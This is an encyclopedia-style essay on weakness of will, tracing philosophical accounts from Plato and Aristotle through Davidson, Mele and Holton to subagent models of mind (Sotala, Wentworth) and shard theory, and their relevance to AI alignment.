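# Akrasia (weakness of will) and subagent models of mind in AI alignment

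## Acting against one's better judgment: Aristotle and later philosophers

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting intentionally against what one judges, at the time, to be the better course. The Greek word means a lack of power, here over oneself, and older translations render it as "incontinence". Philosophers since Plato have argued about how this can happen, and several have concluded that it can't. The topic also comes up in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to.

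In *Weakness of the Will*, Mele (2005) describes Jack, who has a test tomorrow and a friend giving a party tonight. Jack thinks it would be better to stay in and study, but he goes to the party, though nobody forces him and he hasn't forgotten the test. This interests alignment researchers because many theories describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and describe the agent's choices as seeking the highest number. It is hard to say what Jack's numbers are, because he chose the party but judged studying to be better. Mele calls lapses like this a failure of coherence. In alignment writing, an agent's choices are coherent if they don't defeat one another, so a coherent agent doesn't knowingly keep to a worse strategy for its own goals. The question also comes up for reinforcement learning, a training method that gives a system numerical rewards and makes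 the rewarded behavior more likely, since a system could learn to judge one action better and take another.

Akrasia must meet two conditions. First, the agent must act against their own judgment, all things considered, of which available action is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes a man who picks chocolate mousse over dry Wheaties while judging the Wheaties healthier. His choice isn't puzzling, because health was only one of the things he cared about. Second, the agent must still hold the better judgment when they act. If Jack had persuaded himself otherwise by the time he reached the front door, he would simply have changed his mind. Any account of akrasia has to explain cases that meet both conditions, but a surprising number explain a similar phenomenon instead.

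### Denying that it happens

In Plato's *Protagoras* (Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates complains that most people think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. He sets out to show that the popular explanation of bad choices, "pleasure overcame him", makes no sense.

Socrates first gets agreement that people call a pleasure bad only because of what it leads to, such as disease or poverty, and call surgery good only because of the relief that follows. If so, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one quantity, and either word can replace the other. The claim that a man knowingly does what is bad because pleasure overcomes him then becomes the claim that he knowingly does what is bad because the good overcomes him, which sounds ridiculous. Socrates can make sense of this only if the man accepts a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, which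 is a mistake in measuring. Pleasures, like other things, look larger when they are near, and someone who had mastered the art of measurement would correct for the distance. So to be "overcome by pleasure" is just to be ignorant, and Plato has Socrates conclude that nobody willingly pursues what he thinks is bad.

The argument depends heavily on its hedonism. If fun and good marks are different kinds of thing to Jack, the swap of words fails. If there is only one scale, Jack misreads it as he leaves for the party, so he no longer judges studying to be better. Socrates would accept this, since on his view there are no cases of akrasia for the timing test to pick out. His agent is recognizably a maximizer of one quantity, but one who measures it badly.

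The twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached nearly the same conclusion without relying on hedonism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Hare held that the function of "I ought to do this" is to guide conduct, and that only a command to oneself ("let me do this") can settle what to do. He also held that sincerely accepting a command means carrying it out if one can. On this view, someone who says "I ought to do this" but doesn't do it is either unable to, as Hare thought Medea was, or is using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean that other people would say they ought to.

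Both things happen, but they don't seem to cover J. L. Austin's example. An ice cream at High Table is divided into one segment per diner, and Austin takes two. He doesn't snatch them or lose control. He wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse".

### Knowledge that goes idle

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts. If the akratic person acts out of ignorance, Aristotle asks, what sort of ignorance is it, since he doesn't think he ought to act this way before the passion takes hold? Aristotle also rejects the reply that the akratic has only an opinion and not knowledge. Some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know, so lack of conviction can't fully explain akrasia.

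Aristotle's own answer starts from an ambiguity in the word "know". We say that a person knows something whether or not he is using the knowledge. Aristotle thinks it would be strange for someone to act against knowledge he is using, but not against knowledge he has and isn't using.

Aristotle describes practical reasoning as a syllogism in which a particular premise brings the case at hand under a universal one, and the knowledge that goes unused is about the particular case. In his example, a person can know that dry food is good for every man, that he is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry, yet lack, or fail to use, the knowledge that the food in front of him is of that kind. Because every act is a particular act, this gap is enough for him to act wrongly while still holding his general principles.

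Aristotle compares the akratic to someone asleep, mad or drunk, who has knowledge in one sense but not in another. He says that anger and sexual appetite visibly alter the body and leave people in a similar condition. They can still say the right words, but this doesn't show that they have the knowledge in the full sense. Drunk people can recite verses of Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a science they haven't yet absorbed. Aristotle thinks that an akratic who says he shouldn't be doing something is likewise speaking as an actor does on a stage.

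Finally Aristotle goes through the lapse as a piece of psychology. When a universal and a particular premise come together in practical matters, he thinks, action follows at once: if everything sweet ought to be tasted, and this is sweet, then a person whom nothing prevents will taste it. Now take someone who holds a universal opinion that forbids tasting. He also believes that everything sweet is pleasant, and he sees that this is sweet. That last opinion is the active one, and he happens to have an appetite. The prohibition bids him avoid the thing, but appetite can move the parts of his body, and he eats. There was reasoning of a sort behind what he did. "Sweet things are pleasant" doesn't even contradict the prohibition; what opposes it is the appetite. (Aristotle adds that this is why animals are never akratic. They have no universal judgments to go against.)

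Aristotle openly concedes a good deal to Socrates here. He says the position Socrates wanted "actually seems to result", because passion overpowers only perceptual knowledge, the grasp of a particular thing, and not knowledge in the full sense.

Scholars dispute how much further the concession goes. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, sets out two interpretations. On the first, passion briefly dims the person's recognition of what he should do, and his full recognition returns too late. On the second, Aristotle merely withholds the word "knowledge" from anyone who fails to act on it, so the akratic's mind may be perfectly clear and his passion just stronger than his reason. Kraut finds the second interpretation hard to defend, because Aristotle says that the ignorance later dissolves and the man regains his knowledge, and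 one cannot regain a missed action. That seems right about the text. But Aristotle's account then has trouble with the timing test, because at the moment of eating the better judgment is only a form of words. His comparison of the akratic to a drunk also seems to fit Austin poorly, since Austin helps himself to ice cream with finesse.

Aristotle's classification of characters has held up better than his explanation of how akrasia happens. The temperate person has no bad appetites. The self-controlled person has them but refuses to follow them, while the akratic person follows them despite thinking that he shouldn't. The vicious person ("self-indulgent" in the translation) may do the same things as the akratic, but he does them by choice, believing that he ought to. Aristotle compares the akratic person to a city that has good laws but never uses them, and the vicious person to a city that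 uses its wicked laws. He also compares vice to a chronic disease that the person doesn't know he has, and akrasia to epilepsy, because it is intermittent. He thinks the akratic person can recover because that person regrets his actions afterwards.

Aristotle also distinguishes weakness from impetuosity. Weak people deliberate, reach a conclusion and fail to stand by it. Impetuous people, typically the keen and excitable, act on emotion before they have deliberated. Aristotle judges the weak more harshly because they had already deliberated and gave in to a lesser passion. Weakness is the relevant case for the modern puzzle, because impetuous people haven't reached a judgment that they could act against.

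### A verdict that stops short

Most recent discussion starts from an essay that Donald Davidson published in 1970. He pointed to three claims, each of them plausible, that seem unable to be true together. Put in terms of Jack, they are:

1. If Jack wants to study more than he wants to party, and thinks himself free to do either, then he will study if he intentionally does one or the other.
2. If Jack judges that studying would be better, he wants to study more than he wants to party.
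3. People do sometimes act akratically.

The first two lead from judgment to desire and from desire to action, and leave Jack no route to the party.

Davidson kept all three. He argued that judging an action better is different from judging it better *all things considered*. When Jack deliberates, he begins with conditional judgments. In light of the test, studying is better; in light of the company, the party is. He can hold both without contradiction because each takes only one consideration into account. He then judges that studying is better in light of everything he takes to be relevant. This judgment is still conditional, and it doesn't logically commit him to the unconditional judgment that studying is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Hercule Poirot, who may see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard did it.

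The akratic person never takes the last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, Davidson's view even implies that he judges unconditionally in favor of what he does. The second claim therefore holds for unconditional judgments, and the inconsistency disappears because akrasia violates only conditional ones. Jack is irrational because he has broken what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that a person should do what all the available reasons together support, but he hasn't contradicted himself. He has a reason for going to the party but none for going there *rather than* studying.

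Davidson's solution is ingenious, but the standard complaint is that it doesn't cover the hard cases. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, though he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how Sam can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that he is withholding a final judgment. Davidson's agent holds only a conditional judgment against what he does when he acts, whereas Sam seems to hold an unconditional one. *Weakness of Will*, Tappolet's survey, reports that Bratman and Robert Audi both thought Davidson's account fell short of akrasia in the strict sense for this reason.

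Mele gives up the second claim instead. How strongly a desire moves someone need not match how highly he rates its object. Strength also depends on how near the reward is, how vividly he imagines it and where his attention goes. So Jack can go on rating study above the party, with full conviction, while the party pulls harder. (Plato's near and distant pleasures return here in a different role. Nearness now distorts the pull and leaves the estimate alone.)

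If the pull decides what Jack does, though, he may not have acted freely. Gary Watson argued that Jack was unable to resist. Jack can't have chosen not to resist, since that would amount to changing his judgment, and he can't have thought the effort not worth making, since his judgment already implies that it is. Mele replies with a story about a boy, Alex, who decides it would be best to cut his palm and become blood brothers with a friend. He brings the knife close to his skin, then stops. He has dropped his intention without changing his mind about what is best, and he is annoyed with himself. Soon afterwards he tries again without looking, and succeeds. The story is coherent, and his success makes it hard to insist that he was unable to do it the first time. Mele's account seems the best of those that don't divide the mind into parts. But it makes judgment one influence among several,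 so it is harder to explain why acting against it should be puzzling or irrational at all.

Some philosophers doubt that akrasia is always irrational. Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and akratically fails to. In making that judgment, Huck gave weight to Miss Watson's property rights and ignored his own affection for Jim, so what he did may have fit his reasons better than what he judged he ought to do. Defenders of Davidson's view answer that Huck still reasoned badly by his own standards, however well things turned out. Both points seem correct, since a person's judgment about what is better can itself be a poor one.

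### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton thinks that much of this debate is about the wrong thing. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution under pressure from the desires it was meant to defeat. A resolution is an intention formed partly to hold out against inclinations that one expects to have later. In Holton's example, a man who finds all the arguments for giving up meat convincing but keeps eating it is akratic. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in, he is also weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop and never will, there is something wrong with him, but few people would call it weakness of will.

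The word "unreasonable" matters because it can be reasonable to abandon a resolution. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and gives up after one very thirsty day is not weak-willed, and would be at fault for stubbornly carrying on.

Holton's definition doesn't use the timing test. Someone who drops a resolution and immediately persuades himself that it was silly can count as weak-willed, even though he no longer feels any conflict. Holton first claimed that this is what "weakness of will" means in ordinary English, but the claim turned out to be too strong and he withdrew it. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May (2010) ran experiments on how people use the phrase and concluded that it works like a cluster concept. Akrasia and broken resolutions both incline people to apply it, but neither is enough by itself, and the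 moral character of the action also makes a difference. Akrasia and breaking a resolution are still distinct failures, even if people use the same phrase for both.

An Aristotelian reply is that Holton has the order of explanation backwards. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, treats akrasia as the primary failure and the broken resolution as a failed attempt to deal with it. For Radoilska, the akratic person is immature as a valuer. He accepts that some distant good is worth having (Radoilska's example is writing a historical novel) without feeling its attraction, while the attraction of a drink is obvious. The conflict keeps coming back because it stems from an undeveloped sense of what is good, and people make resolutions in response. This account fits the repeat offender with the steaks very well, but it fits the two days without water less well, since that case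 involved no neglected good. Radoilska also disagrees with Davidson about the act itself. Aristotle said that akratic acts are voluntary but not chosen, and Radoilska takes this to make them "pre-intentional", whereas Davidson's definition requires them to be intentional.

### Dividing the mind

Another way to explain how the judgment and the contrary desire can be present together is to assign them to different parts of a person. Plato does this in Book IV of the *Republic*, where Socrates takes a different line from the one in the *Protagoras*. He starts from the principle that the same thing can't act in contrary ways, in the same part of itself, towards the same object, at the same time. A man who stands still and waves his arms is no exception, because one part of him rests while another moves. But people are often thirsty and unwilling to drink. Something in them urges them to drink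 and something holds them back, so Plato concludes that these must be two different things, which he calls appetite and reason.

Plato uses the story of Leontius to argue for a third part of the soul. Leontius noticed some corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look at them, but was disgusted at himself for wanting to. He covered his eyes for a while, then forced them open, ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill. Plato attributes Leontius's anger at his own desire to this third part, spirit, which normally sides with reason.

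Leontius clearly passes the timing test, since he is still objecting while he looks. Plato's parts of the soul are distant ancestors of the subagents in Kaj Sotala's model, which are parts of a mind with their own goals and beliefs. But dividing the soul brings back Watson's worry in a new form, because if appetite opened Leontius's eyes, it isn't obvious that Leontius himself did. It is also unclear where the division should stop, since so many of a person's desires conflict.

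Davidson moved in this direction in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that akrasia makes most sense when distinct sub-systems within the mind operate with some independence. On a natural reading, each part is a body of beliefs and desires that is rational within itself and can supply its own practical reasoning, and the irrationality lies between the parts. John Heil objected that akrasia can be explained without dividing the mind. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, which takes Davidson's side, discusses Heil's case of Wayne, who insults a student against his better judgment. If Wayne's desire to insult the student was stronger than his own assessment of its worth, that alone would explain the insult. Heil seems to be right about a single outburst, but division is more useful when the winning part has a settled outlook of its own and the same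 reasons recur every time.

Philosophers have mostly felt forced to choose between saying that people act against their best judgment and saying that every action rests on a best judgment. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, Jeff Sebo keeps both claims by allowing a person two best judgments at once. Suppose a man has a "work self" that cares slightly more about work and a "family self" that cares slightly more about family. They share a life, so they settle on a compromise and attribute it to "me": I value the two equally, and I leave for work at nine. One morning the family self is in control and would rather stay in bed. The man can then think that *I* have most reason to leave at nine, while *the part of me currently in control* has most reason to leave at ten. If he leaves at ten, he acts against the first judgment and on the second.

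Sebo argues by analogy with a family that acting against one's better judgment can be rational. A family member may think that the family has most reason to move to California, but that she herself has most reason to try to get them all to New York. It would be odd for her to act on the first thought and buy a one-way ticket to California. Sebo doesn't think this excuses every case, since the parts of a person usually have strong reasons to keep to their compromise.

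Both judgments are present when the person acts, so the account passes the timing test by construction. It is less clear that the wider judgment is still a *better* judgment. Sebo says that the conception of "me as a person" describes what someone is like in general, or on average, and that the narrower conception describes who he is at the time of action. If so, a person could easily take "I have most reason to leave at nine" as a fact about his average self and set it aside, much as Hare's speaker notes what other people would say he ought to do. Sam, with his bottle, seems to mean more than that. Sebo thinks that which part is in control depends mostly on the situation: the role the person is playing, how tired, hungry or drunk he is, and perhaps whether he has just smelled fresh bread.

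## Sotala's model: weakness of will as disagreement among parts of the mind

Sebo's account doesn't explain how one part of a person takes control from another. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI risk, proposed a mechanism in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of posts on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The series began in January 2019, and by late 2023 Sotala was applying it to AI. People usually think of themselves as agents who act on their beliefs to achieve their goals. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, calls this view a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that hides details but can't predict all their effects.

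Sotala built the model from earlier ideas. One comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, whose *The Society of Mind* describes the mind as a crowd of "agencies" with names like Work, Anger and Sleep. Another source is Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy in which clients talk to parts of themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* gives the example of a client who looks inward for the part that is sabotaging a relationship, finds a snake called Sabby, and negotiates with her. Sotala writes in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* that at first he read the Wikipedia article on the therapy twice and decided both times that it was nonsense. He also draws on the theory of a global workspace in the brain, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. In Sotala's model, the parts communicate partly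 through this workspace.

### Protectors

Sotala's post *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (March 2019) starts from the fact that people usually correct themselves. If someone shows Sotala a faster order for his daily chores, he will probably just adopt it. He asks why people sometimes see that their behavior makes no sense and continue anyway.

His first answer is that one subagent can overrule another. A default planning subagent looks for the best thing to do and does it. Protectors, which Sotala takes from Internal Family Systems, try to keep the person out of situations that were once catastrophic. If a plan resembles the start of such a situation, a protector overrides it. The person may feel that he is failing to do the sensible thing, but if the protector is right about the danger, not switching to that plan is the better strategy for the person as a whole.

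Problems start when a protector prevents one bad outcome by causing another. The planning subagent may notice this, but it can't overrule the protector and has no direct access to the protector's goals. It might eventually find a plan that avoids both outcomes, but Sotala thinks waiting for one could be dangerous, and that the mind therefore adds another protector instead.

Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. Eric's first protector makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he promises too much and has no time for himself, but saying no still feels unsafe. A second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. This helps only partly, since he can't avoid everyone. Eventually a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Eric still says yes and means it, and he keeps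 apologizing for what he hasn't done. After a while people stop asking him to do anything important.

Sotala thinks that most people's stacks of protectors work fairly well. A stack goes wrong in very stressful surroundings, or when someone moves to surroundings it doesn't suit. One protector then triggers the next, leaving little opportunity for planning. Sotala's remedy is to revisit the memories that gave rise to a protector. If Eric can take in that nobody will punish him now for refusing, the protector can relax.

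Eric is an invented case, and Sotala described the posts at the time as a rough sketch of an intuitive model. Still, protectors would explain why the same person fails in the same way for years and seems to have reasons for it, which Mele's account does little to explain.

### Bids

Sotala's second answer concerns habits. When he gets bored, he looks at his phone, and seeing something interesting reinforces the habit. On reflection, he thinks he was better off when his mind wandered, because wandering gave him ideas and motivation. He tries to resist, but the compulsion grows until he looks. This is akrasia as defined here, because he still thinks he shouldn't look.

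To explain how the phone wins, Sotala uses a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against particular actions, but the muscles can carry out only one action at a time. A strong bid leads the basal ganglia to inhibit the competing systems, which weakens their bids further, until one action dominates. Sotala gives the example of a diner at Jurassic Park. While the hunger system is winning, the basal ganglia inhibit the threat system, so the diner doesn't leap up from the table for no reason. When two velociraptors come through the window, the threat system's bid becomes much stronger, the basal ganglia inhibit the hunger system instead, and the diner runs.

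A subsystem's bid for an action depends partly on how likely it thinks that action is to be the best one. The brain also weights each subsystem's bids by how much its concern matters in the situation. Sotala compares the result to an implicit calculation of expected utility, in which protectors get especially large weights. He gives no figures, so those below are invented, with each bid simplified to confidence times weight.

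| Part | Action it favors | Confidence | Weight | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning subagent | Let the mind wander | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Phone habit | Check the phone | 0.6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Part concerned with writing | Let the mind wander | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Protector against painful thoughts | Check the phone | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 |

If only the first two parts are active, the phone wins by 4.8 to 4.0, even though the planning subagent is more confident. Now suppose he pictures the essay he might write if he let his mind wander. That brings in the third part, and wandering wins by 5.0 to 4.8. On a bad evening the protector joins in as well, and the phone wins easily, by 7.8 to 5.0. The protector is only 30 percent confident, but its weight is large. (Adding bids up like this ignores the inhibition between systems, which would widen the gaps.)

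The planning subagent can't simply raise its own weight. Minsky thought that an agency able to switch off sleep, hunger or pain directly would soon kill its owner, so it has to act indirectly, through other agencies. In his own example, Work used Anger to hold off Sleep when he kept himself awake over a problem by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, though the problem had never interested Challenger.

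Changing a habit is indirect too. A person first practices noticing the urge to reach for their phone. Once they notice it, a goal-directed subagent can bid for a replacement, such as smiling and attending to pleasant sensations in the body. If the replacement feels better, reinforcement gives the bid for it more weight until it wins without the goal-directed subagent's help.

Sotala uses research on two modes of control to explain why some habits change much faster than others. Goal-directed control slowly compares the likely outcomes of actions, while habitual control runs a trained response to a cue. Long practice and stress both favor habitual control. An experienced driver can steer by habit while chatting on the phone, but if someone steps into the road, goal-directed control has to take over, and the switch takes time. In one model Sotala cites, the brain tracks how uncertain each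 system's predictions are, and the more reliable system takes control.

He concludes that people can change a behavior when three conditions hold:

1. The mind as a whole gives a high enough probability to the new behavior being better.
2. No heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector, is blocking it.
3. The person's life has enough slack for the new behavior to get a trial.

### Does the person know better?

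Sotala argues that people who can't drop a habit, despite seeming to know that they should, don't actually know it. Some of their subsystems think the change would be good, but others remain unconvinced, so the system as a whole judges that it should carry on as before. This is very close to Socrates' view that nobody knowingly does what is worse.

Whether any akrasia remains in this model depends on whose judgment counts as the person's. When Sotala is on his phone, he acts against his better judgment if that judgment is the planning subagent's, but not if it is the whole system's. The second reading also risks being circular, because the evidence for what the system judged is mostly what the person did. On that reading, nobody could ever act against their judgment.

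Sotala's model predicts that habits should be hard to change when the brain has real grounds to doubt that changing them is worthwhile. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, whereas he has read about its harm in studies. Distant rewards may never arrive. Checking the phone is usually disappointing, but occasionally it turns up an article better than anything a wandering mind would have produced. This explanation is plausible for phones and food but seems less so for nail-biting, where it's hard to see what the unconvinced subsystems doubt.

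The philosopher Neil Levy makes a related suggestion in *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a collection of short essays on the Brains Blog. He suspects that many people who seem akratic are wrong about their own best judgment. For example, they report what they ought to do for their health and mistake this for their judgment about what to do all things considered. But Levy doubts that a single mechanism explains every case.

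### Haas's three systems

Julia Haas, a philosopher who works with computational neuroscience, retains the concept of akrasia, which Sotala's conclusion nearly eliminates. Haas published the account in 2018 as *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* and summarizes it in the Brains Blog collection. It uses three decision systems, which *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) also describes. The deliberative system searches a tree of possible actions and their consequences. The habitual system stores how well each action has worked in each kind of situation, and doesn't look ahead. The third system is hardwired and makes people automatically approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones.

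Each system estimates the value of the options and how accurate that estimate is likely to be. The system with the highest expected accuracy then directs the choice, even if another system predicts a better outcome. Haas assumes that a person's judgment comes from the deliberative system. Akrasia can therefore occur whenever one of the other two systems directs the choice.

Davidson described lying in bed, remembering that he hadn't brushed his teeth, and judging that on balance he should stay there. He got up and brushed them anyway. According to Haas, his deliberative system selected the right action that night, but his habitual system controlled what he did because it had a long record of success with toothbrushing. Haas explains Austin's ice cream example differently. The sight of the dessert triggers the hardwired system, which prunes the "don't eat" branch from the deliberative tree,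 so eating is the only option left and Austin can do it quite calmly.

The first explanation is better. If pruning removes the alternative, it is hard to see how Austin can still judge it to be better. A referee raised this, and Haas replied that the options a person is conscious of may not match what happens in the decision systems. That may be true, but then the conscious judgment does not match the output of the system that was supposed to supply it.

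On Haas's account, habitual akrasia should also go away on its own, because the habitual system keeps learning. Davidson should get up to brush his teeth once or twice, regret it, and stop. That fits toothbrushing but hardly fits someone who has broken the same diet for ten years. Sotala's protectors better explain why such behavior persists, because a protector that prevents an experience also prevents the person from finding out that it would have been harmless.

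The evidence for habits is good in rats but much weaker in people. Experimenters trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then paired the reward with something unpleasant. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with long training carried on, apparently out of habit. Agnes Moors, a psychologist writing in the same Brains Blog collection, cites a 2018 series of five attempts to find habit learning in humans, all of which failed. Moors thinks that most akrasia is a conflict between two goals. A smoker who wants to stay healthy may keep smoking to relieve stress, and may not realize how bad the stress is. If Moors is right, the velociraptor half of Sotala's model is better supported than the phone half.

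### Are the parts agents?

Zina Ward, another contributor to the Brains Blog collection, warns that a theory that divides the mind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". P. J. Eby, who helps clients change their habits, raised a similar objection on LessWrong. Eby agrees that the brain can activate several conflicting programs at once, and thinks this is enough to explain akrasia. In Eby's view, calling the programs agents adds nothing, and dividing a person into little people doesn't explain the person in terms of anything simpler. It also makes any behavior too easy to explain, because one can always posit a part that wants it.

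Eby points out that reinforcement doesn't have to be consistent across a whole life. Deciding to have a drink feels good immediately and the harm comes later, so a person can learn both to drink and to punish himself for drinking, without any part of him wanting either. Eby also worries that people who believe in parts treat them as enemies, or blame them for desires they would rather not admit are their own.

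Sotala replied in October 2019 and conceded most of the theoretical point. He had meant to contrast a single top-down system with many separate learning mechanisms, and Eby's programs already fit the second description. He admitted that thinking in terms of agents had misled him in places and said he would write some of the earlier material differently. But he thought that a passive description (a stored record of threats, and a response to each) just described how a "protector" works. He also found the language of parts useful in practice, because it led him to ask what purpose a bad habit served.

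Eby seems right about the phone, since a cue, a response and a reward explain the checking, and a subagent that "wants" to check is only a name for them. (Shard theory, a later proposal, starts from learned influences of roughly this kind.) Eric's case is harder to settle. If his second protector is a trained response, it should keep producing the same avoidance even when that no longer keeps requests away. If it is anything like an agent, it should find new ways to keep them away, such as letting his phone battery die. Nobody in the exchange reports trying this fairly direct test.

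### When disagreement is incoherent

Even if the mind consists of disagreeing parts, a person's choices can still be coherent. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, showed this in *Why Subagents?* (August 2019) with an agent choosing pizza. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would accept a free swap.

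No utility function over the pizzas describes this agent. If one topping had higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it, and if the two were equal, it would be willing to swap either way. Its preferences are *incomplete*, since it neither ranks one topping above the other nor is indifferent between them. But nobody can exploit it. To drain an agent's money, a trader needs a cycle of preferences, in which the agent pays for each swap and ends up back where it started. This agent refuses the first swap, so the cycle never begins.

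A committee of two describes the agent exactly. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, and each can veto any trade. Write each pizza as a pair of utilities, pepperoni member first:

- plain cheese: (0, 0)
- pepperoni: (1, 0)
- mushroom: (0, 1)
- both: (1, 1)

The committee accepts a trade only if neither number falls. It will go from plain to pepperoni and from pepperoni to both, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, which lowers the first number, or mushroom for pepperoni, which lowers the second. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, though some need more members. His main real example is a market, which is hard to exploit but has no utility function of its own, because the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and they won't agree to redistribute it. He guesses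 that human behavior is closer to a committee's choices than to a single maximizer's. The argument shows only that a committee could describe such choices, so Eby could accept it without believing that the mind has parts.

In Sotala's model, the parts of the mind have weighted bids rather than vetoes, and the difference matters for coherence. If the weights never changed, adding up the bids would rank every option, and the person would have an ordinary utility function. But the weights change with boredom, stress and hunger. Suppose a man pays a dollar in the morning to lock his phone for the evening, then pays another dollar in the evening to unlock it before the lock has had any effect. He spends the evening on his phone, as he would have anyway, but has two dollars less. This is incoherent by anyone's standard, including that of both parts. If the parts had vetoes, the phone habit would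 have blocked the lock in the morning, and he would have kept his money.

A protector comes closer to having a veto, because its weight is so large that other bids rarely matter. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggests applying the committee model to people by leaving out the parts too weak to affect a decision, so that those that remain look like a committee that must agree. Eric's behavior may therefore be more coherent than the phone-checker's, even though he is miserable and the phone-checker loses only a little each day, because Eric is stuck rather than going in circles.

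Being stuck also has a downside. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, recounts an argument with Wentworth in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which distinguishes being impossible to drain of money from taking every guaranteed gain. In June 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell published a sequel, *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that parts with vetoes would do better to agree on complete preferences.

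In an invented example, the committee has one slice of pepperoni and one of mushroom. On Monday someone offers two slices of pepperoni for the mushroom slice, and the mushroom member vetoes it. On Tuesday someone offers two slices of mushroom for one of pepperoni, and the pepperoni member vetoes that, so they still have one slice of each. If they had agreed beforehand to accept any two-for-one trade, they would have finished with two of each, and both members would have been better off. Such an agreement sets an exchange rate between mushroom and pepperoni. Once the members have agreed on exchange rates for everything, the committee's preferences are complete and it acts like a single agent with a utility function.

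But the agreement has to be binding, because after Monday's trade the pepperoni member has three slices and would do best to veto Tuesday's trade. The work self and family self in Sebo's example have the same problem at nine in the morning, when the part that would rather stay in bed is in control.

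## Shard theory: values as learned impulses that depend on context

In Sotala's model, some parts of the mind, such as a protector, come from an old disaster, and others, such as a phone habit, come from repetition. According to shard theory, nearly all of a person's values come from one process, reinforcement. Quintin Pope, then a computer science PhD student, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed the theory in a September 2022 essay. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is strongest in contexts similar to those where it led to reward before. Pope and Turner wanted to know how people come to value things, partly because a good answer might help predict what values a given course of training will produce in an AI.

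### From juice to plans

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex starts out largely random. Genes shape how it learns, but they don't wire in concepts such as "juice".
2. The brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and learns from its mistakes, which gradually gives it a model of the world. Machine learning researchers call this self-supervised learning.
3. Simple reward circuits, which genes do wire in, strengthen the thoughts and movements that led to a reward, so that they become more likely in similar situations.

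Suppose a baby waves its arms about and happens to bring a juice pouch to its mouth. Sugar on the tongue sets off a reward circuit. The circuit can't recognize juice or identify which of the brain's recent computations led to the sugar, so it strengthens many of them. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, suggests that the rule might be as crude as strengthening whatever ran in the last thirty seconds and wasn't already running just before. This also strengthens useless twitches, but they don't build up because they don't reliably lead to more sugar. The impulse that builds up is something like "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it".

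The baby then learns related responses for other situations, such as turning around for a pouch behind it or crying until an adult brings one. Together these responses make up its juice shard. As the baby's model of the world improves, the shard becomes attached to juice as the baby understands it, not to the reward signal that strengthened the shard. In a social example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

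Once the child can plan, several shards may be active at once, and they bid for different plans. A shard bids in whatever ways have tended to get its plans chosen in the past. If remembering the taste of juice has often led to a trip to the kitchen, the juice shard will tend to bring up that memory. If the child has never tried pointing at the pouch, the shard has no particular tendency to make the child point.

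### How shards differ from subagents

Pope and Turner say explicitly that shards are not full subagents. Unlike subagents, most shards have no world model of their own and do no planning. The child has one picture of the kitchen and one planning process, and many shards influence that process. Pope and Turner think most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is.

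The two models also differ on where the parts come from. A subagent can have inborn desires, like the hunger system of Sotala's diner at Jurassic Park, whereas a shard exists only through past reinforcement. In shard theory, hunger belongs to the hardwired circuitry, and the shards are a person's learned ways of getting food.

The gap is narrower in practice than this suggests. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who wrote a critical summary of shard theory in December 2022, had contrasted the theory with subagent models. Sotala replied that many of his subagents are also inactive most of the time and just carry out trained responses, and Chan agreed that Sotala's work was closer to shard theory than to the usual subagent models. The main remaining difference is that Sotala starts with agents, some of which can be simple, while Pope and Turner start with reflexes, some of which can grow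 into planners.

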